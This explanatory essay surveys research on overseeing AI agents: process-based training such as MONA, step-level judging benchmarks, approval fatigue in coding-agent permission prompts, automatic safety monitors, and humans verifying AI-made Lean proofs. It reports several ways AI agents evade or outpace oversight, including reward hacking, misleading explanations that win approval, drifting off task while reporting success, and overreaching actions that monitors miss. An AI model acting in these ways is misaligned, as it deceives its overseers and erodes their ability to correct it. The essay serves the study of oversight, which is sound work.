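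The best agent trained this way never hacked the task, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes takes some skill, and an agent that usually fails to push in one box may not be able to cheat either. Its low success rate is also weak evidence that learned approval doesn't work, because it trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. The predictors also had examples of hacking to learn from, which developers would not have for hacks that nobody can recognize, the kind MONA is mainly meant to prevent.

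### Could such an agent do anything important?

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an AI that thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes an action. A human auditor occasionally rates a proposal before anyone carries it out, and only these ratings train the AI. Byrnes agrees that this would stop developers from accidentally rewarding small grabs for money or influence, which might otherwise grow into larger ones. But he thinks it could also make the AI far less capable, and he doubts that such an AI could get anything significant done.

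Judging each action is hard partly because the auditor lacks context. Suppose the AI is designing an airplane and proposes to email a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers the steel for its bolts. This could be the right question, but an auditor would need to know a great deal about the design and about metallurgy to tell. The auditor would also have to rate this email above thousands of similar ones that lead nowhere, so judging it reasonable would not be enough.

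This is a demanding standard. If only one of 1,000 plausible proposals advances the project, an auditor who gives top marks to that one and to 1% of the useless ones will give top marks to about eleven proposals. An AI that chooses only by marks would then pick the useful proposal about one time in eleven, although the auditor is right about 99% of the proposals.

Byrnes sees a similar problem when the AI needs information. It might propose to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. The purchase is a good idea only if the AI really is unsure, which the auditor can't see. The AI will therefore propose purchases that look useful to the auditor, which may not be the ones it needs. Like Farquhar and colleagues, Byrnes also expects the AI to miss moves like AlphaGo's.

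Byrnes argues that no human employee works like an AI trained this way. Even a lazy employee cares a little about what happens after they send an email, because they will have to deal with the reply or face their boss next week. He compares the AI to someone who believes, every time they press "send", that the world is about to end and that their boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven.

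The comparison correctly describes what the training rewards, but it may not describe the resulting agent. A language model has already learned from text by people who pursue projects, so it doesn't pick blindly among 1,000 proposals. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, models that train only on predicting the next word still produce coherent paragraphs. Byrnes himself warns that his argument assumes an AI that learns more like a human brain, and may not apply to language models. But a model can bring harmful habits from its earlier training as well as useful ones, and MONA would not necessarily remove the harmful ones.

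Better ratings would also reduce this disadvantage. The agent can explain why the email is necessary for the airplane, a second AI system can look for flaws in the explanation, and the auditor can read the project's history. This should work well when the missing context fits into an explanation that the auditor can check. It works less well when the agent's reason is a hunch from months of work. An agent whose ratings depend on its explanations may also learn to write misleading ones.

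Many tasks allow more mistakes than Byrnes's example suggests. An agent that can undo small mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, can make many of them and still finish useful work. The objection is strongest where progress depends on a few unusual steps whose value an overseer would not see.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes a more positive case for supervising the process instead of the outcome. Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, points out that the outcomes of some important tasks come too late to learn from. For example, nobody can train a system on the effects a policy will have in thirty years. If the alternative is no feedback, ratings that miss some brilliant steps may still be the best available.

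Ought's examples also count against the claim that steps people endorse achieve nothing important. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it in space, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. But the example doesn't show that an outsider could have approved the steps, because the people who endorsed them were experts who could test many of the parts on the ground.

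Ought addresses the problem of missing context by dividing long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. For a question about iron supplements, a system might search for papers, check whether each study assigned people to groups at random, discard the weak studies, and summarize the rest. Someone can rate each step without knowing the answer to the whole question. But Ought concedes that training on outcomes can almost always improve any one measure of performance. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already outperformed systems built from understandable parts.

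### A shortage of time or of ability?

The objections so far depend on overseers being unable to understand what the agent is doing. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that in the more important cases, overseers could understand any particular action given enough time, but they can't spend that long on every action. The purpose of better oversight methods would then be to reduce the time it takes to produce good ratings.

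Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and a careful rating takes ten minutes. Rating all of them would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Rating a random 1% would take 21 people. That sample can be enough for training, but it can't stop harmful actions among the other 99%. To stop those, someone has to rate each risky action before the agent takes it, as with the permission prompts in some AI products, and the agent may have to wait.

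If raters are short of time, developers can collect far fewer ratings and make each one much more careful. Shlegeris suggests that this might work better, especially if larger models need fewer examples to learn. He also thinks that the first very dangerous systems may not be much smarter than people. It seems implausible to him that one of their harmful actions would escape notice if a project used its whole budget to examine it.

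Some difficult judgments are within human ability. The programmers who missed a security flaw until someone told them to look for one already knew enough to find it. But "given enough time" can cover very different cases. A reviewer who thinks that MD5 protects passwords well can find out in an hour that it doesn't. A club chess player might need ten years of study to judge Kramnik's pawn move, and that time would help only because the player would learn to do the task.

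Nor does more time always remove errors, as Hübner found with his annotated games.

### Research that is hard to judge

Some AI companies hope to use AI agents to research how to make more capable successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this research contains many tasks for which extra time may not be enough. Their argument doesn't assume that the agents are trying to deceive anyone.

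They call these tasks "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". The tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photo is also fuzzy, since it is hard to say exactly what makes something a bus, but people are good at it. Deciding whether we can learn anything about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one is fuzzy too, and people may repeatedly make the same mistake.

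Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each of which halves the odds that its successor is secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the odds start at 1 to 1 and the papers are independent, they fall to 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. But if all ten papers depend on the same assumption about how models work, together they may lower the odds little more than one paper would, leaving a risk of about 33%. A reviewer could check every paper, find no errors, and still approve a dangerous system.

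Splitting the work into smaller questions doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to judge how much each experiment matters and how the answers depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say nobody yet knows how often this is true of safety research.

They also expect training on human approval to make the remaining errors harder to find. If reviewers reject the mistakes they notice, agents learn to avoid those and keep making the ones reviewers miss. MONA does not prevent this, because a misleading paper can win approval in a single step. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check for this.

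Other sciences have these problems too. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues worry that safety researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because the result that proves them wrong could be a catastrophe.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this research. He distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, work that resembles ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. He expects AI to help first with the experiments, whose predictions researchers can test, and thinks the results could then help people evaluate the conceptual work. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models much faster than biologists can on animals, and can inspect and change every part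 of a model.

Carlsmith agrees that a final judgment about safety has to go beyond the experiments, since nobody wants to test it by letting a dangerous system fail. But he notes that engineers routinely make such judgments, because they understand rockets and reactors well enough to predict how a new one will behave. Bowkis and colleagues are less sure that the experiments are easy to separate from the final judgment. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model must choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens, and each choice can bias the final assessment.

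Neither side has measured how well people judge such work. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments with tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, so that the experts' verdicts serve as reference answers. Researchers could use the same design to test Shlegeris's claim, by giving some non-experts ten minutes per judgment and others ten hours. Companies could improve oversight by paying for longer reviews if errors keep falling with more time, but not if errors level off and the non-experts keep making the same ones.

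## AI agents at work: judging actions in long runs

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model chooses an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command. A program carries out the action, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. A run may contain dozens or hundreds of these steps, and judging them differs from judging lines of mathematics.

A solver can cross out a wrong line of algebra with no harm done, but an agent may be unable to undo deleting the wrong folder or emailing the wrong customer. A judge therefore needs to catch such mistakes before the agent acts.

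Many of an agent's steps are also experiments. An agent that doesn't know where a company keeps its invoices may have to open three folders to find them. Opening the first two contributes nothing to the result, but it would be unfair to call that a mistake.

An action can also be wrong only because the agent failed to do something else. Suppose a customer tells an airline's AI agent that they have travel insurance, and the agent refunds their ticket. If the agent never checked that the insurance exists, the refund is a mistake, but a judge can't tell this from the command alone because the command itself may be flawless.

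### Good steps in failed runs

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 runs by having five AI models attempt the same 200 tasks. Annotators labelled all 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, much as OpenAI's labellers did for PRM800K. A step was neutral if it was reasonable but achieved little, for example because a valid web address failed to load. After a harmful step, every later step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

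Two annotators labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. The annotators had computer science degrees and could consult official solutions and notes from three AI models. The notes might have pulled both annotators towards the same label, so a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the notes. Their labels matched the original ones 84.1% of the time, which suggests the notes had a modest effect at most.

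The four collections of tasks gave quite different results:

| Tasks | Helpful steps in failed runs | Helpful steps in successful runs | Harmful steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require several facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 25.5% | 82.3% | 14.0% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 27.1% | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Customer service conversations (τ²-Bench) | 47.3% | 89.3% | 8.0% |
| Sequences of tool calls (BFCL) | 64.3% | 91.8% | 3.8% |

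In the last collection, nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed runs were helpful. About 55% of all steps in the collection came from failed runs, and the share was still about 46% among helpful steps. An overseer who approved every step would have been right about most of them and still ended up with many failed runs.

The share of helpful steps also depends on when the first mistake happens, because of the rule about later steps. In the Wikipedia and web research tasks, agents often made a mistake on the first step, such as calling a tool incorrectly, which could spoil every later step. In the customer service tasks, they usually started well but later broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request.

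The rule also helps explain why Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of good steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Suppose two agents make the same fatal mistake on their third step. One stops there, so two of its three steps are good (67%). The other takes seven more steps that all depend on the mistake, so two of its ten steps are good (20%). Neither completes the task, but a developer who rewarded the share of good steps would favour the agent that gave up.

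Fan and colleagues also tested 20 AI models as judges. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the annotators' labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first harmful step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. Newer models would probably do better, but one difficulty comes from the task itself. Judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, because the usefulness of a search often depends on what the agent does with the results later.

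An earlier benchmark, *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), prevented mistakes from affecting later steps. Whenever annotators marked a step as wrong, they had to correct it before the agent could continue. This produced a verified answer for every task, but only because the annotators could supply the correct steps.

### Where a run turns bad

When a run fails, the overseer may want to know which step to blame. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, studied this in agents that use websites. They defined the *key step* as the first serious mistake that the agent never corrected and that was connected to the failure.

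In one run, the agent had to find young cats in Seattle. The location field on the website already contained "Columbus, OH", and the agent's "Seattle, WA" was added to it instead of replacing it. The key step came when the agent submitted the combined text without checking the field. It then retyped the city repeatedly until the run was cut off. Each attempt looked sensible by itself, and a monitor based on the agent's own confidence never raised an alarm.

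People and an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, each identified the key step in 150 failed runs. Their choices were at most one step apart in 80% of the runs. In a run of 16 steps, a random guess would come that close less than a fifth of the time. But the people and the AI judge had both read the whole run, knew that it had failed, and followed the same written guide. Even after the key step, the agent might still have recovered if it had continued differently.

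Noticing the problem during the run is harder. Pan and colleagues trained simple monitors to estimate, from the steps so far, whether a run had gone wrong. Monitors trained to treat every step of a failed run as bad stopped about 90% of successful runs. This fell to about 28% when they were trained to treat only the key step and later steps as bad. With the alarm set to stop at most 20% of successful runs, the best monitors caught about 44% of failed runs at some point between the key step and the end.

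In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) compared two AI judges. They were training a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and used the model QwQ-32B to label its steps as good or bad. To check these labels, they had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 500 of the steps by the same rules. They also labelled 50 runs themselves.

These figures for agreement are easy to confuse, because each compares different judges:

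| Study | Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Two human annotators with solutions and AI notes | Every step | 89% |
| Fan and colleagues | New annotators without AI notes, and the original labels | Every step | 84% |
| Pan and colleagues | People and Gemini 3.5 Flash | The key step of a failed run | 80% within one step |
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers and QwQ-32B | Every step | 84% |
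| Kim and colleagues | QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 | Final answers | 91% |
| Kim and colleagues | QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 | Searches | 77% |
| Kim and colleagues | QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 | Reasoning steps | 56% |

On reasoning steps, the two AI judges agreed barely more often than by chance (kappa was 0.12). Under the rules, a reasoning step was good only if it drew something useful from the documents or identified a specific gap in what the system knew, so the judges had to assess progress. A final answer is easier to judge, especially since QwQ-32B had the correct one to compare it with. The sample contained only 50 reasoning steps, so the 56% is imprecise.

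None of these studies measured whether the human judges could have done the tasks themselves.

### Approving actions one at a time

People who use agents at work rarely have an official solution to compare each action with. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

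If 97% of the commands are harmless, a 97% approval rate could be exactly right, as long as the users reject the harmful 3%. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, as reported by Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run without asking for any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

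This could mean that experienced users learn to watch the run as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. But part of the change may be mechanical, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing an action and can only interrupt. Anthropic adds, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that asking for approval was the default setting, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

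People who check an agent's code may still pay little attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This may be sensible for harmless actions such as reading a public file. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without looking closely more often than those who didn't. Reviewing the code afterwards would not reveal, for example, that the agent had sent a password to another server.

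Sometimes an approval request doesn't contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The approval process contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some cases involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even an expert can't judge this step without opening it.

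Reviewers may also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But they may have learned which agents' work they could trust, and the records don't show how many errors they missed.

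*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. People may click "allow" out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure. A tool that learns from these clicks to approve similar actions automatically could repeat their careless approvals indefinitely.

### Do people notice a dangerous action?

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an artificial environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automatic check built into Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands.

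The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This looks like *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because nearly every request is harmless. Some of the decline could also arise because testers who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth.

Adding these testers to the automatic check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they rejected just six commands that it let through.

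Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their employer's database. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers probably missed them more because they weren't paying attention than because they couldn't recognize the danger.

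People with less technical knowledge did much better in another experiment. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, another relied on an automatic check, and a third set rules in advance for when the agent could act, had to ask, or must never act.

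The third group blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who had to approve each action and about 54% for the automatic check. The rules did little because people mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133.

The 60% in Yan's study is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's, although Yan's participants presumably knew less about computers. They practised on examples first, saw only 18 requests, and had to reject more than a third of them. The requests described the actions in everyday terms. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command among many good ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but both suggest that technical skill isn't the only thing that limits a judge.

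Yan's study also suggests that fewer requests don't automatically lead to better decisions. People who set their own rules received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved more of the unwanted actions.

### What single approvals miss

Even a perfectly attentive person can miss harm that arises only from the combination of several actions, each of which looks harmless by itself.

Omissions are harder still to judge, because the overseer gets no request to review when an agent fails to make a backup. The overseer can notice the omission only when a later action depends on the missing step, and only if they know that step should have come first. A checklist like the one the intensive care nurses used can help, if someone has written one for the task.

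An agent can also drift away from its goal while each action still looks reasonable. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent semantic drift". For example, an agent might open the settings page of the wrong account and then change every setting correctly. Some of the failed runs in the study ended with the agent reporting that it had finished the task.

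### Reviewing milestones or whole runs

One remedy is to review the work whenever the agent completes a meaningful part of it. Wei and colleagues let a small, cheap model do most of the work while two simple monitors checked the run. When one detected that the agent was stuck, a stronger model took over. When the other detected a milestone, the stronger model compared the task with the actions since the last milestone and with screenshots from before and after those actions, then judged whether the agent was making progress and whether the screen showed what the user wanted.

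On a set of desktop tasks, this system succeeded 58.2% of the time and cost $0.05 per task. Checking at fixed intervals instead succeeded 55.1% of the time and cost $0.07. On web tasks, this system succeeded 58.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for fixed intervals. The small desktop model alone succeeded 43.3% of the time, and the stronger one 60.1%.

The timing of reviews therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show that a person who can't do the task could review milestones well. The reviewer was more capable than the agent and could take over when the agent failed. The milestone monitor also missed about a third of the milestones.

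Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger units of work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan gives them a chance to notice a missing step or a misunderstood goal. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Approving a plan also doesn't prevent an irreversible mistake in carrying it out.

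Judging the whole run makes omissions and drift easier to see, but step ratings can still help. Fan and colleagues had AI judges choose among eight attempts at each web research task. One judge chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it considered only whether each run had succeeded, and 64.2% of the time when it also used its step ratings to choose among the runs it considered successful. Another judge improved by only about 2 points. Choosing among finished attempts is useful if they are harmless and the user can discard seven of them, but by the end of a real run the agent may already have done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

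### Automatic judges that intervene in time

To prevent harm, a judge must act after the danger becomes visible and before the harm is done. Suppose an agent has to email a report about customer complaints to a manager. Reading the complaints is part of the job, so stopping the agent there would be a false alarm. If it then adds an outside address to the recipients, the judge should ask the user about it. If the agent is about to send the email and the user hasn't answered, the judge should stop the agent.

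Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained an automatic judge to decide before each action whether to continue, ask or stop. The training data mark the first step where the risk is visible, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step where someone can still prevent the harm. Training rewards the judge most for continuing before the risk is visible, asking while a question can still help, and stopping at the last opportunity. The judge also learns from its false alarms by writing rules about when a suspicious action is harmless. It keeps only the rules that excuse none of the known violations used to test them.

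Gu and colleagues compared their judge with others on five sets of runs:

| Judge | Unsafe runs it missed or caught too late | Safe runs it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent (built to judge whole runs) | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| AgentDoG (built to judge whole runs) | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
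| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

The two judges built for whole runs missed the fewest unsafe runs, mainly because they flagged most runs, safe or unsafe. StepSafe struck a better balance between missing unsafe runs and flagging safe ones, although the two large commercial models did better still without special training. Every judge in the table that flagged only a minority of safe runs missed about a fifth or more of the unsafe ones.

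The larger StepSafe would interrupt a quarter of safe runs, which few companies could tolerate in daily use. But the test included many safe runs that closely resembled unsafe ones, and interruptions can be far rarer in ordinary work. An early version of Anthropic's automatic check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by agents working for the company's own employees, though it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

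### Which actions should reach a person?

A person has limited attention, so it makes sense to focus it on the actions that could do lasting damage. Anthropic's system sorts actions roughly this way. Reading and searching files requires no check because it changes nothing. Editing files within the project requires none either, because the user can review and undo the changes later. The automatic check examines nearly everything else, including most commands and anything that affects other systems. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user for input.

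This fits what developers told Wu and colleagues. They wanted reliability before giving agents more freedom, but in more than half of their answers they also asked for clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user can undo the action. Someone who can't tell whether a database command is correct could then at least insist on a backup before allowing it.

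The mistakes of Anthropic's check also suggest that people are still needed to say what they have agreed to. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program) may mean only the copies on their own computer, but the agent starts deleting the ones their colleagues share. Even a user who couldn't have written the command can answer the question "Do you also want to delete your colleagues' copies?", because they know what they meant.

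Such questions help only if people read them. Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when an agent makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its own experiment suggests such reviews offer little protection if the reviewer has just approved fifty routine commands.

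## Cases: proofs and moves that experts could check but not find

In autumn 2026, mathematicians and physicists had to decide whether to believe AI solutions to problems they had failed to solve for decades. Most studies of judges don't measure whether the judges could have done the task, but in these cases there is good evidence that they couldn't. In 2010, for example, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran an online project that tried and failed to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a claim about many-sided shapes. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that an OpenAI model has since disproved it.

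A case like this can show that people can check something they couldn't find, and how they did it, but not how often this works, because people mostly write about the successes. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, then published 722 papers in October 2026 on the 372 where it had made progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it gave the model.

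The count of known errors is incomplete too. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean, a sign error invalidated the three withdrawn papers, and none of them came with Lean code. Roughly 400 of the 722 papers had no such code, and nobody knows how many errors remain in them.

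### A judge that cannot find hard proofs

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and even if it equals 2k. Someone could write:

- the first number is 2a + 1 and the second is 2b + 1, by the definition of "odd"
- their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, by the rules of addition
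- this equals 2(a + b + 1), by the distributive rule
- so the sum is even, by the definition of "even" with k = a + b + 1

A checker compares each line with the rule that is supposed to justify it. If the third line were 2(a + b), the checker would reject the proof. Proofs in Lean look different and contain far more detail, because their writers have to justify every step "all the way down to basic axioms and rules", as *Theorem Proving in Lean* puts it.

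In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, stress that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, not whatever produced the proof. The kernel checks a proof by a famous mathematician exactly as it checks one by an unknown AI model, whereas physicists ignored Joe Weber's 1996 paper because of his record.

Lean's kernel, which only checks proofs, can check every step almost perfectly but has practically no ability to find a hard proof. In *The internals of Lean*, van Doorn (2024) distinguishes a proof assistant, which checks a proof that the user writes, from an automated theorem prover, which searches for one. In principle, anyone could turn a checker into a prover by feeding it every possible text until it accepts one. But with an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 characters, and interesting proofs are much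 longer.

Whoever writes the proof has to do more work to make this possible. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. Twelve referees studied it for about four years and were 99% certain that it was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that computers could check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. AI has made writing such proofs much faster. In 2026, Anthropic's models took 11 days to write 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

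Lean checks only whether steps are valid, so it will accept a proof full of detours. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about packing balls in 24 dimensions that had about 500,000 lines until someone cut it to about 200,000. Lean had accepted the original even though at least 60% of it was unnecessary.

The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of a soundness bug, which meant the kernel could accept a proof of something false. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel makes such an error much less likely to go unnoticed.

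### What the checker leaves to people

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

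People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but accidentally requires a to be greater than 0 and less than 1. No whole number meets this condition, so the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

To catch such mistakes, a person has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. They can skip the proof, which is an enormous saving when the statement is short. But Xena's examples show how much the reading can vary:

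| Theorem or conjecture | What someone must read to understand the formal statement |
|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions, in a library of which the statement uses over 250,000 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 lines |

These lines are in addition to Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose definitions human experts have already checked. In the second example, an AI system wrote the definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

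According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that an AI system proved it. The classification gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, so if a wrong definition had left one out, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This reasoning is good, but it rules out only errors that make the statement false. A list that was too broad could still contain every finite simple group, which would make the theorem true but weaker than intended.

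Short statements in familiar terms are much safer. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines of Lean, and Mathlib contained a formal statement of it years before anyone had a proof. This probably helped the Lean community endorse within weeks the proof by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician who worked with AI. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the community was fully confident in the proof after computer checks, while explaining the argument remained a separate task.

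Readers can also misunderstand what a computer check covers. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean code meant the main result had been checked would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

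Even running the check can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check it on.

Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, warns that a statement's meaning can change after someone has read it, as people update the libraries its proof depends on. If Lean's developers removed zero from the natural numbers, for instance, the false version of Fermat's theorem would become the true one without anyone editing it. Guu calls the unchecked meanings that pile up in a growing library "semantic debt". People build on definitions that nobody has compared with the mathematics they are supposed to express, and every successful check makes it more tempting to skip the comparison.

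### Yang–Mills: was it the right theorem?

Physicists use quantum Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. It makes excellent predictions, but for decades nobody could prove that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An OpenAI model proved it in Lean in October 2026. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

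Five physicists and mathematicians, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, formed a committee to assess the proof. One member, Arthur Jaffe, knew the question unusually well because he and Edward Witten had written its official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

Lean had already checked the proof line by line, so the committee did not need to. In a statement of November 3 in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the formal definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version agreed with the written one. They had reported their verdict by November 25, so the work took weeks, while the referees of the Kepler proof had needed years.

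According to Douglas and colleagues, the formal theorem that OpenAI first submitted did not quite show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, because what it proved could also be true of other theories. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

To write these tests, the committee had to know which properties a Yang–Mills theory must have, but not how to construct one. Similarly, Aristotle's pilot knows what a rudder has to do but need not be able to make one. The committee still needed to know a lot of physics, because someone who knew Lean but little physics could have confirmed that the original proof was valid without suspecting that the theorem was too weak.

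The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier human work that the construction builds on. A proof checker can't detect this either, because a step's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it first.

### A counterexample too large to look at

Someone walking along the edges of a cube can get from any corner to any other in at most three steps, which is the number of faces (six) minus the number of dimensions (three). In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that this difference is always enough steps, even for shapes with many more dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture remained open. It allows many more steps, as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of faces and dimensions.

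OpenAI published its model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on November 24, 2026. That same week, the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts accepted the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* because it came with a Lean certificate, though she had not read the proof. Six days after publication, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that no person had yet verified it. At that point, only a computer had checked the steps, and experts had accepted the result because of that check.

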